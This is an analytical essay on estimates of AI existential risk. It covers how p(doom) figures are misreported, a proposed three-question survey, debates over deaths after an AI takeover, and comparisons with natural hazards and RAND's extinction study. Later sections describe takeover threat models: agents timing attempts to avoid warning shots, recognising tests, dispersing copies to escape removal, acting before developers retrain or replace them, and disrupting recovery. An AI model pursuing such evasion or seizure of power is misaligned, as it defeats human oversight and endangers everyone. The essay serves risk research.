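Figures that cover several outcomes are often reported as if they covered only extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives AI Impacts' 14.4% as the mean estimate of "extinction risk" within 100 years, leaving out disempowerment, although it warns that definitions of doom vary. IT Brew's *What’s so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) makes the same omission with the 5% median, which it calls an average. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) introduces a list of p(doom) figures as estimates of human extinction, though its own footnote defines the term as existentially catastrophic outcomes. The figures for extinction alone cannot be higher than those reported, but nobody can say how much lower they are, because the respondents did not divide their answers by outcome.

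Headlines can merge different outcomes even when nobody gives a number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". The headline refers to extinction, but people could survive an irreversible loss of control.

Treating the chance of a failure as the chance of doom is a more serious mistake, because it assumes that every failure ends in doom. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) defines p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction and lists Amodei at 10–25%. If Amodei's figure is the chance of a civilization-scale disaster, the chance of an unrecoverable outcome also depends on how likely such a disaster is to be unrecoverable, which he didn't estimate. Using Carlsmith's 40% for permanent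 disempowerment would give 4–10%, and using the Good Judgment superforecasters' 5% would give about 0.5–1.3%. These conversions are only illustrations, since both estimates are conditional on a trillion dollars of damage rather than a civilization-scale disaster. Shendruk also changes Hubinger's deadline from "within the next decade" to "by 2030".

Some figures assume that AGI or something like it will exist, which readers can easily overlook. In their abstract, Grace and colleagues write that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The 38% comes from the question that assumes high-level machine intelligence, and the higher percentages come from the three questions that don't. *An International Agreement* keeps the condition when it quotes the 38%. For someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, a 10% risk given AGI adds 5 percentage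 points to the unconditional total. Ignoring the condition matters less to people who now think AGI is nearly certain, since the conditional and unconditional figures are then almost the same.

Readers can also go wrong by comparing figures that use different thresholds. Hadshar's table of forecasts includes Carlsmith's 14% and the tournament superforecasters' 2.13%. Carlsmith's figure is for a trillion dollars of damage, a threshold given in a footnote, while the superforecasters' figure is for the death of a tenth of humanity. A reader who missed the footnote would conclude that Carlsmith thinks an AI catastrophe is more than six times as likely as the superforecasters do.

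Good Judgment's superforecasters gave the trillion-dollar failure a 10.4% chance, nearly five times the tournament superforecasters' figure for mass deaths, despite a deadline 30 years earlier. The two groups and their questions differ in other ways, but most of the apparent disagreement between Carlsmith and the tournament may come from the difference in thresholds. Mixing thresholds also distorts estimates of conditional lethality. Dividing the tournament superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by Carlsmith's 14% gives about 3%, while dividing it by their own figure for catastrophe gives 18%.

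Ord's figure creates a similar problem in the same table. His 10% is about 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but it covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential and has a deadline 20 years later, as Hadshar notes. The definition may also affect how AI compares with other risks. Ord puts the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war, while the superforecasters put it at about five times. AI could plausibly take control of the future from people without killing them, which is much harder to imagine for nuclear weapons. A definition that includes such outcomes should therefore raise AI's relative risk. Hadshar nevertheless writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between risks.

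### What one number is good for

A single question has the advantage of being short, which matters when 85% of the researchers contacted don't reply and the rest answer questions on many other subjects. It also covers every route to the outcome, including those a survey designer hasn't thought of. For example, a respondent can include the accumulated dependence on AI that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, which involves no single decisive incident.

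People who answer a single question also avoid the errors people make when multiplying probabilities, and they don't have to interpret vague intermediate steps like the one Garfinkel objected to. The total may be all that someone needs to decide whether AI deserves attention at all, provided that the people whose estimates are being compared have the same outcome and deadline in mind.

If every route to the outcome passes through a given failure, neither the occurrence probability nor the conditional lethality can be smaller than the total. Hubinger's figure implies that any such failure has more than a 10% chance of happening and more than a 10% chance of killing everyone if it does. Shendruk lists Yudkowsky at above 95%, which would put both parts above 95%. People who share a high total therefore can't disagree much about the split, while people who share a total of 5% can, as the example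 of Ruth and Omar shows.

For the same reason, people can't use a low or moderate total to decide whether to expect a warning shot, how far to revise the estimate after a failure, or whether to spend the next dollar on prevention or recovery. A combined figure also makes evidence harder to use. Shendruk objects that p(doom) isn't based on data, since AI has never caused extinction. Splitting the figure makes clear which part any new data should change, though it doesn't supply the missing data. She cites a database of over 1,600 incidents in which AI allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Records like these can help people estimate how often AI systems fail, but they are very little help in judging whether humanity could recover from a global disaster.

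### Three questions instead of one

A survey could separate the two probabilities by asking three questions. The draft below uses the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe so that people can compare the answers with existing forecasts.

1. What is the chance that, by the end of 2100, AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years?
2. Suppose that happens. What is the chance that humanity never recovers, meaning that it goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future? Include cases in which people had already lost control before the deaths.
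3. Suppose it doesn't happen. What is the chance that AI nevertheless causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control by the end of 2100?

The first answer is the occurrence probability and the second is the conditional lethality. If the answers are A, B and C, the total is

A × B + (1 − A) × C

The second question has no deadline, so a disaster in 2098 that leads to extinction in 2105 still counts. The third question covers a quiet loss of control, which a threshold based on deaths would miss. Suppose one respondent answers 10%, 50% and 1%, and another answers 2%, 50% and 5%. Both totals are 5.9%, and both respondents think a catastrophe has an even chance of being unrecoverable. But the first thinks most of the risk comes from a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people, while the second thinks most of it comes without such a disaster.

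The survey could also show each person the combined probability their answers imply and let them revise those answers, which would catch some errors in multiplying. A random half of the sample could answer only the combined question, to measure how much splitting the question changes the result. AI Impacts already varies its wording in a similar way.

These questions still combine extinction with a permanent loss of control. A survey designer with room for a fourth question could ask how much of the probability in the second answer comes from extinction. A designer more interested in warning shots could replace the 10% threshold with a smaller disaster, as long as all three questions refer to the same event.

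## Estimates of how many people die if AI takes control

An AI takeover is one kind of failure, in which misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power. A few researchers have estimated the chance that everyone dies if a takeover happens, and their estimates range from about 25% to nearly 100%.

When takeover is the intermediate event, people have already lost control, but it is still uncertain how many of them die and whether people ever regain control. Almost all the published estimates cover deaths.

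### Greenblatt's calculation

The most detailed estimate is in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research. He guesses that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would, on average, kill about half of the people now alive. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and the inputs are his own guesses.

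Extinction here means that every human dies as a result of the takeover and within 300 years of it. Greenblatt also counts people as dead if an AI changes them, without their informed consent, into extremely different people, for instance by rewiring their brains to approve of the AI. He doesn't count people as dead if an AI scans their brains and runs them as computer programs (uploads), provided they agree or would accept it on reflection.

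He considers three ways a takeover could kill people. After winning, AI systems might expand industry so far that they boil the oceans or take the planet apart for materials. They might want people dead because training left them with odd preferences about humans. Or they might kill people in order to win, or to keep power that is still insecure.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths he expects |
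|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A large share of people die in a further 10% of cases |
| Active motives to kill | 4% | Many people die in a further 4% of cases |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average, including the extinction cases |

The extinction figures add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. (The 5% applies only if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, and treating the three causes as independent gives about 22%, but the inputs are too rough for the difference to matter.) In the other 75% of cases, he thinks about 35% of people die. Average deaths are therefore

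25% + 75% × 35% ≈ 51%

Greenblatt doesn't show how he gets the 35%, but his other numbers give roughly the same result. He expects industrial expansion to kill about 30% of people on average, with about 14 percentage points of that coming from cases without extinction. Dividing those 14 points by the 85% of cases in which expansion doesn't cause extinction gives an average of about 16% of people killed in those cases. The same calculation gives about 21% for the takeover itself and perhaps 3% for active motives. If the three causes are independent, 64% of people survive all of them and 36% die (own arithmetic).

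Some commenters on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thought it put deaths from the takeover itself much too low. People could still threaten an AI only slightly more capable than humanity by launching missiles or building a rival, and killing nearly everyone would remove that threat. Greenblatt was moderately persuaded of his lower estimate by human coups, which usually kill a small share of the population. But, as one commenter objected, coup leaders usually hold back because they want people to rule, and an AI wouldn't need any. Greenblatt makes a better argument about timing. An AI that is steadily gaining power has little reason to begin a massacre that might provoke a strong response, and little to gain from one after it has won. He accepts that having many rogue AI systems in different positions makes it more likely that one of them would benefit from killing people on a huge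 scale.

### What it would cost to spare people

Greenblatt agrees that if AI systems held all the power and had no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die. His estimate is far below 100% because he thinks a very weak reason would usually be enough for them to spare people. To do so, the AI systems would mainly have to pause their industrial growth while they built shelters and moved people into them. He thinks this would probably take less than a month and very likely less than a year. The delay would permanently reduce the resources they could reach, because the universe is expanding and probes that leave later can reach fewer galaxies. But he puts the loss at well under a billionth of everything the AI systems could eventually use. Keeping people only as uploads might reduce the loss to around a trillionth.

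Paul Christiano, who reasons in a similar way, estimates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. A billionth would then be about $100,000 a year, far less than humanity spends protecting animals it has no use for.

Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least this slight motivation to keep people alive. He first puts the chance that it wouldn't be enough at 20%, then lowers that to about 15% because he sees a 30% chance that the AI systems would care much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources on it. The motivation therefore exists and is enough in about 72% of takeovers. Some AI systems may also not want to expand quickly, which lowers the chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity from 28% to about 25%.

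An AI's slight concern for people could fail to keep them alive for several reasons. An impatient AI might value the coming month so highly that delaying to save people would sacrifice much more than a billionth of what it cares about, although such an AI would also have less reason to seize power and more reason to accept a deal. If several AI systems were racing for resources and couldn't agree to slow down, any one that stopped to save people might lose a large part of its share. An AI might also just neglect to save people, as people and organisations often neglect easy things they care about only slightly. And if an AI needs to kill people to win, or wants them dead, such slight concern won't stop it. Even if slight concern keeps people alive, it may not preserve the Earth.

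The motivation to spare people could come from the AI itself or from others who reward it for doing so. Those others might be aliens it meets or partners in acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt gives a 35% chance that AI systems would care enough on their own. He gives a 75% chance that trade would provide enough incentive, if the AI systems care about acausal trade and nobody offers them a stronger incentive for a different outcome.

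If those two chances were independent, there would be an 84% chance that at least one source of motivation exists, almost exactly his original 85%. But Greenblatt accepts that they are correlated, because if humans wouldn't bother to rescue other humans, AI systems and aliens probably wouldn't either. This correlation and the conditions attached to the 75% both lower the combined figure. He has become more pessimistic, and now gives about a 35% chance that industrial expansion kills most people and about a 25% chance of something effectively like extinction. Replacing the 15% in his original sum with that 25% raises the total chance of extinction from 24% to 34% (own arithmetic).

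One reader accepted the structure of Greenblatt's argument but put the chance that AI systems would care even a little, for any reason, at no more than 10–15%. Because Greenblatt assumes that a complete lack of motivation means extinction, this change alone would raise the risk of extinction through industrial expansion from 15% to at least 85%. This single input can account for most of the difference between his estimate and the most pessimistic ones.

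### Christiano's figures

In 2023, Christiano guessed that the chance of an AI takeover was 22%, with 15% from AI systems that humans build and 7% from systems that those AI systems build. He also guessed that there was a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

Only 11 of those 20 percentage points come from takeover. The other nine come from causes such as more destructive wars or terrorism during a period of very rapid change. Dividing the 20% by the 22% would therefore give a meaningless and much too high figure for deaths after a takeover. The 11 points are half of the 22, which fits Christiano's statement elsewhere that a takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. Deaths more than ten years after powerful AI arrives could push the share above half.

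Christiano uses "most humans" to mean more than half, so his estimates don't give the chance of extinction after a takeover. They are closer to Greenblatt's estimate that half of people would die on average. Christiano says his numbers have about half a significant figure, and that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another.

### The case that everyone dies

Yudkowsky and Soares defend a much higher figure in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title's claim is conditional on someone building superintelligence, and takeover is a later step. If building superintelligence nearly always leads to everyone's death, then a takeover must be nearly certain and must nearly always kill everyone. The title thus implies that lethality given takeover is near one, even when lethality is defined most narrowly, as extinction. Soares explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking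 that people would die as a side effect of AI systems rearranging the world for their own purposes.

In *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares argues that an AI indifferent to people has several sufficient reasons to kill them. It can burn living things for energy. This is worthwhile as long as they yield more energy than it takes to collect them, even though the Sun has vastly more, because the AI can harvest both. It can also enclose the Sun to capture its light, which would freeze the Earth. And people who have just built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first. Soares thinks that taking people apart would be easier than guarding against this forever.

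He also doesn't think people could survive by being useful. When cars replaced horses, the number of horses fell dramatically, and most of those left are alive because some humans like them. An AI that could rearrange the matter in a human body into a better worker or trading partner would have no economic reason to keep the human alive.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, Yudkowsky calculates that the Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. He compares asking a superintelligence to let that sunlight through to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that isn't a reason for him to pay. Yudkowsky also argues that the easygoing AI some people hope for, which would take a little energy and leave the rest, wouldn't protect anyone from later AIs, because companies will keep building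 more tenacious systems that solve harder problems and earn more money.

This is a good answer to people who think the size of the solar system makes indifferent AI safe, but not to Greenblatt, who also expects an indifferent AI to kill everyone. Soares only briefly discusses an AI that cares slightly about humans. He says in his post that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, once it is highly capable and has reflected on its goals, is almost as hard as solving alignment completely.

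John Clark Levin also estimates a high death toll, but for a different reason. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, he expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. If an AI's factories began to boil the oceans, people would fight, and either they would win or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. He gives a 29% chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% die. He puts expected deaths given takeover at about 89%. That figure follows if everyone dies in the 29% of cases, half of people die in the 8%, and none of the remaining 63% involves a takeover. If he calculated it this way, he assumed that a takeover could not be nearly bloodless, but an AI that gained power gradually might give people no clear moment at which to fight.

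### Christiano's reply and the best answers to it

Christiano replied to Soares that the argument has to be quantitative. If killing everyone gains an AI only a billionth or a trillionth of its resources, even a tiny preference for or against people matters more than the gain. Humans would spend more than a trillionth of their resources on many things, including respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. They also spend far more than a millionth on the wishes of weaker creatures, although they evolved without any deliberate effort to make them kind. Companies train AI systems to imitate humans and reward them for seeming kind, so Christiano sees no good reason to expect a million times less kindness from them. He could accept a 50% chance that an AI wouldn't care at all, but not 90%.

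He still thinks billions of deaths are about as likely as not after a takeover, for reasons that don't depend on indifference. AI systems at war with one another might need to grab resources quickly, even if they would lose almost nothing by waiting a few days in peacetime. Weaker systems might kill people because they have no other way to ensure victory. Others might dislike humans, or want to turn the Earth specifically into a giant data centre.

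Soares conceded that his post dealt only with truly indifferent AI, and said he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But he argued that this wouldn't save the people who actually exist. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans*, a page in the book's online supplement, compares such an AI to people who want to preserve nature but might still want to remove the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve people would probably want to edit them to suit its other preferences. Even a pure wish to give people what they want can go wrong in many ways. An AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or decide that nearly all animals count equally and build a paradise for nematode worms.

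Christiano thinks this makes kindness look stranger than it is. When people try to help an animal and see that it hates the help, they usually try something else. An AI with ordinary respect for others' wishes wouldn't have to answer every question in moral philosophy before deciding not to kill them. The exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to expect that an AI would keep people alive and warp them instead of killing them. Greenblatt would count much of that as death, so part of the disagreement is about what to call the same outcome.

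A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* raised an objection about scale that seems harder to answer. A billionth of the reachable universe may be a whole galaxy. Suppose an AI likes having humans around but chooses the best use of each galaxy separately. It will spare humans only if they are the best use of some galaxy, and if it cares about them only slightly, they almost certainly aren't. Similarly, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than devoting 1% of their pantry to apples.

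Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of concern, which would make an AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources no matter how much that billionth could buy. People often have values like this. Even fairly committed utilitarians, who judge actions by the total good they do, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. His critic thinks this is a quirk of human psychology that a much more capable mind is unlikely to share.

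This objection is stronger than the worry about distorted kindness because it applies even to an AI that fully understands what people want. It would also defeat Christiano's comparison with human spending if the AI's other desires never weakened as it gained resources. Neither side has much evidence on this. Present AI systems often treat people kindly, but none has had to give up a galaxy's worth of resources to do so.

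### Deaths and permanence

All of these people could agree about how many would die and still learn nothing about whether humanity would recover control. If x is the chance of extinction given a takeover, and r is the chance that any survivors never regain control, then

P(unrecoverable given takeover) = x + (1 − x) × r

The table compares Greenblatt's 25% for extinction with a much more pessimistic 90%. The values of r are illustrative.

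| Chance that survivors never regain control | Unrecoverable, if extinction is 25% likely | Unrecoverable, if extinction is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 92.5% | 99% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 95% |

If survivors never regain control, conditional lethality is 100% however many people die. The death toll affects it a lot only if survivors have a good chance of regaining control, and nobody in the dispute estimates that chance. Christiano also gave a 46% probability that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of powerful AI, and that figure includes his entire 22% probability of AI takeover. He therefore treated every takeover as irreversible, whether or not it killed anyone.

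There is a good argument for a high r. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced AI civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance that humans would ever seriously inconvenience it to much less than one in a billion. If guarding people takes so few resources, an AI has less reason to kill them, but the same guards would prevent them from regaining control.

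In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) used a different method, making rough estimates from sets of events thought comparable to an AI takeover or AI-caused extinction. The expected degree of AI control over the world was far higher than the chance of human extinction, and Freitas-Groff placed existential risk somewhere between the two. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale for people to live on in a terrarium while an AI used the rest of the universe. They disagree with Greenblatt about how likely people are to survive a takeover, but all three think it would be a disaster even if people survived.

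### Decisions that depend on the death toll

Greenblatt thinks most people should act much the same whether a takeover would kill 25% of people on average or 90%, and whether extinction is 10% or 90% likely. This is right for anyone who mainly wants humanity to keep control of its future and thinks a takeover would be permanent. For them, reducing the chance of takeover by one percentage point reduces the risk of an unrecoverable outcome by the same amount, however many people a takeover would kill.

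Lowering the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point saves, on average, about 20 million people now alive if a takeover would kill a quarter of them, and about 74 million if it would kill 90%. For someone who cares only about people now alive, either number justifies an enormous effort at prevention, but the difference can reverse a decision when prevention also leads to deaths.

The dispute over how many people a takeover would kill matters to people who weigh faster medical progress against safety. In an invented example, delaying advanced AI by a year lowers the chance of takeover by one percentage point, and the AI will prevent nearly all deaths from disease and ageing if all goes well. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, so up to that many people could die because of the delay. The delay would save 0.25% of the population on average if a takeover killed a quarter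 of people, and 0.9% if it killed 90%. Someone who counted only present lives would reject the delay in the first case and accept it in the second. They would also reject it using Greenblatt's estimate of 50%, because the delay would then save 0.5%.

The expected death toll would matter even more to a government that was losing to AI systems and could still damage them by launching nuclear weapons or destroying its own power grid. Almost any such attack would be worth the risk if defeat meant certain death for everyone. But if most people would survive defeat, the attack might kill more people than surrender would, and the government would have to decide how many deaths it would accept to keep control.

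The value of work that makes a takeover less deadly without preventing it also depends on these estimates. Developers might try to give AI systems a weak but stable concern for people in case stronger alignment fails. On Greenblatt's original numbers, guaranteeing slight concern would raise the chance that it exists and is enough to spare people from about 72% to 85%. Yudkowsky and Soares's view implies that the same work would achieve almost nothing, and that narrowly failing to instill the right concern could leave people in a state worse than death.

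The estimates also affect what campaigners should tell the public, since many people care more about whether their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. Christiano thinks that saying death is certain, rather than 50% likely, adds little to the case against a takeover and makes the people who say it look unreasonable. Soares has considered adding a footnote saying that an AI might store people's minds and run them again later, though he doesn't find this particularly comforting.

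## Asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war compared with misaligned agents

The dispute about deaths after an AI takeover is largely about AI systems' goals and how they would pursue them. An asteroid has no goals, so researchers can estimate its conditional severity from its size and from how well people could survive the aftermath. A misaligned agent, unlike an asteroid, could act in ways that make recovery less likely, such as hiding, waiting and interfering with repairs. But some of these actions matter only if the agent is very capable, and even an agent trying to kill everyone would find the last survivors hard to reach.

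### Hazards without goals

For asteroids, researchers estimate how often each size strikes and how much harm it would do. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports that astronomers have worked out the paths of about 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, and that the chance of one this large hitting the Earth in the coming century is about 1 in 120,000. The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago, and probably killed off the dinosaurs, was about ten kilometres across. Ord thinks humanity might survive another like it, but that the risk of extinction would be high. He thinks an impact by an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across would carry a lower risk, but he doesn't rule out extinction.

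The conditional lethality of an impact is an average over the possible sizes:

P(extinction given impact) = sum over sizes of P(size given impact) × P(extinction given size)

One published estimate puts the chance of an asteroid more than a kilometre wide hitting Earth in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred such impacts involves a ten-kilometre asteroid, which has a 50% chance of causing extinction, while the smaller ones have a 1% chance. The average is then about 1.5%, and the chance of extinction by asteroid in the coming century is about 1 in 8 million. The smaller asteroids account for two-thirds of that risk because they are so much more common.

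The evidence on pandemics comes from past outbreaks. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that the diseases Europeans brought to the Americas killed 90% of the indigenous population, but he knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic alone could cause human extinction. Infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

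No large nuclear war has happened, so researchers rely on climate models. Xia and colleagues (2022) estimate that a war between India and Pakistan could kill over 2 billion people, and one between Russia and the United States over 5 billion, which is more than 60% of humanity. Reisner and colleagues (2019) expect milder effects because they think burning cities would put less soot into the upper atmosphere. ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would badly weaken people's ability to deal with other threats.

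The long survival of humans and their ancestors also limits how large the natural risks can be. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019) used this record to put the chance of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 a century. Baum warns that this may be too reassuring, because modern civilization has weaknesses that earlier humans didn't. There is no such record from which to estimate the risk from misaligned agents.

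### Why the last survivors are hard to reach

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), divide the path to extinction into three phases. The origin is how the harm starts, scaling is how it becomes global, and the endgame is how it reaches everyone. People have a defence in each phase: they can prevent the catastrophe, respond before it becomes global, or survive it and rebuild. The chance of extinction is

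p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that the catastrophe happens, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe causes extinction. If the intermediate event is the global catastrophe, e is the conditional lethality in its narrowest sense. If it is the original catastrophe, the conditional lethality is g × e. For a large asteroid g is close to 1, since the first damage is already global. People can only deflect the asteroid beforehand or prepare to live through the aftermath.

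Most hazards without goals would probably not kill the last survivors. Some people work on submarines, live in communities with little outside contact, or have several years of stored food. A hazard might reach them all by being everywhere at once, like a burst of gamma rays from space. People might spread it, as they spread diseases, but it would still have to reach those who meet almost nobody. Or it might leave survivors who die out later because it has ruined their environment or destroyed abilities they need. An asteroid impact that blocked sunlight for long enough could cause extinction this way.

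Otherwise, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think, a hazard would reach everyone only through extraordinary bad luck. The remaining possibility is what they call agency risk, in which somebody or something deliberately tries to reach everyone. This includes human attackers as well as AI. Their AI example is a system that rapidly and unexpectedly becomes more capable, then kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives.

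### A power law and its limits

Analysts often describe the sizes of disasters with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme events are rare but much less rare than a bell curve would suggest. The simplest is a power law. For an event that kills at least 10% of humanity, it gives

P(kills at least x) = (10% ÷ x)^a

where a is the exponent. If the exponent is 1, an event that kills at least twice as many people is half as likely. The chance that the event kills at least 95% of humanity is then 10 ÷ 95, or about 11%. This and the other figures in the example are illustrative arithmetic, not estimates for any real hazard. They depend heavily on the exponent: an exponent of 2 gives about 1%, and an exponent of 0.5 gives 32%.

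The top of the curve is a bigger problem because a power law has no upper limit. Nearly all of the 11% therefore belongs to events that would kill more than 100% of humanity. Counting those events as extinction gives a 10% chance of extinction. Cutting the curve off at 100% and rescaling the rest instead gives a 0.6% chance of killing at least 95%, and a chance of about 1 in 14 million of leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive, the forecasting tournament's threshold for extinction.

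Data on smaller disasters can't show which analyst is right, because the answer depends on whether the hazard can reach the last survivors. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that anything able to kill 99.9999% of people must be able to reach almost everyone. The 8,000 or so survivors might therefore be in much more danger than their survival so far would suggest.

For a misaligned agent, the rest of the curve may be wrong too. When an agent tries to seize power, its early results affect its later chances. If people catch it early, they can cut off its computers and money, leaving it less able to resist, whereas early success gives it more resources to resist with. Partial success may therefore be unstable, with most attempts ending in either the agent's containment or its total control.

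Suppose misaligned agents make 1,000 attempts to take control. People contain 950 before much harm occurs, stop 10 only after a tenth or more of humanity has died, and permanently lose control in the other 40. If harm includes both death and permanent disempowerment, 50 attempts harm at least a tenth of humanity, and 40 of those harm nearly everyone. The conditional lethality is therefore 80%, although only 4% of all attempts succeed. Under a power law with an exponent of 1, about 5 of the 50 would be total losses, rather than 40. Someone who had seen only the contained attempts couldn't tell from their sizes that total losses were possible.

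This clustering is a conjecture, because nobody has data on such contests. It also isn't unique to agents, since epidemics tend either to die out early or to spread widely, although they slow down as they run out of people to infect. A contest with an agent could also end between the extremes, with a stalemate, a division of power, or Sotala's case of an AI system that acts too early and kills hundreds of millions of people without taking over.

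### What an agent can do that an asteroid can't

In discussing clean-up, Carlsmith contrasts misaligned agents with nuclear contamination, which doesn't try to spread or avoid removal. He accepts that pathogens and computer viruses are closer to misaligned agents, because evolution or a programmer has shaped them to copy themselves, but they can't plan. An AI system that malfunctions without seeking power is more like the nuclear case, because the power it already has limits the harm it does, and it won't fight to keep that power.

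Progress in a clean-up is less secure when the thing being removed resists. A crew that has decontaminated one field can usually move on to the next, but people who remove a misaligned agent from one network may have to defend that network while they search the others.

An agent can also adapt to defences. Carlsmith describes a case of adaptation that involved no planning. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast simulated organisms reproduced, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop reproducing during it. When Ofria randomised the test, they evolved to speed up their reproduction only some of the time, so some still passed. An agent that understood why people were testing it might not need generations of trial and error to do the same.

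Adaptation makes it harder to judge a defence by its past performance. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, note that traditional methods of hazard analysis work best when engineers can trace an accident to a broken part and the system doesn't learn or develop new abilities. AI can break those assumptions, and a system that includes it can be dangerous even when every part works as intended. Carlsmith adds that engineers made planes and rockets safer by learning from many crashes, each of which did limited harm. Engineers have much less room to learn this way from agents that become harder to stop as they gain power.

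The choice of timing also affects conditional lethality. An asteroid is as likely to arrive when people are prepared as when they aren't, but an agent that can judge its chances will avoid attempts it expects to fail. For example, an agent might have one opportunity to seize power permanently in each of 100 separate worlds, with a 2% chance of success in 90 of them and a 60% chance in the other 10.

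| | Attempts | Successes | Failures | Conditional lethality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that always tries | 100 | 7.8 | 92.2 | 7.8% |
| Agent that tries only at 60% | 10 | 6 | 4 | 60% |

The careful agent succeeds slightly less often overall, but its conditional lethality is much higher, mostly because it avoids attempts that would have failed. Those failures would have been warning shots, and without them people have less reason to improve their defences. If waiting also gives the agent better opportunities, the total risk could be higher than if it had always tried.

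Carlsmith thinks the period in which agents openly try to gain power and fail could be short, or might never happen. An agent that knows enough to understand why power is useful may also know enough to avoid getting caught. But waiting is risky for the agent, because its developers might retrain or replace it, or a rival might act first. It might therefore reasonably make an attempt that is unlikely to succeed.

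Removing only some copies of a misaligned agent is much less useful than removing all of them. If people have a 99.9% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, they have a 37% chance of finding all of 1,000 copies but less than a 0.01% chance of finding all of 10,000. Wide dispersal would protect the agent just as it protects people from other hazards. But the chances might not be independent, because identical copies could share a weakness that lets people find or disable all of them at once. A surviving copy would also need computers, electricity and time before it could do much harm.

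Finally, an agent can interfere with recovery. The soot from a nuclear war eventually clears, and it doesn't react to survivors' efforts to grow food. An agent that is still active might anticipate plans for survival and disrupt them, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out. It might also cut communications or undermine the trust that people need to organise a response. The Americas after 1492 are a partial precedent. Many indigenous people survived the epidemics, but the colonists remained and wanted the land for their own purposes.

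### RAND's search for a path to extinction

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They thought people were too adaptable, numerous and dispersed to be wiped out. They looked for counterexamples involving nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count a global collapse with survivors as extinction.

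The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. The explosions couldn't reach everyone, the fallout couldn't cover all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

Pathogens were harder to dismiss as an extinction risk. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. The researchers thought an attacker could probably achieve even higher lethality, but an AI would still have to find and kill communities that had isolated themselves. They didn't rule out extinction this way, but they couldn't determine whether it was likely.

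RAND researchers found that ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, but that deliberately producing much stronger greenhouse gases on a large scale might not. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their report as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although it was unclear what AI would contribute.

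The study therefore doesn't establish its original hypothesis, but it gives good reasons to think that extinction by these three methods would be very difficult. None could happen by accident. An AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. Scientific American reports the team's view that an AI without all four would fail. Vermeer also thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

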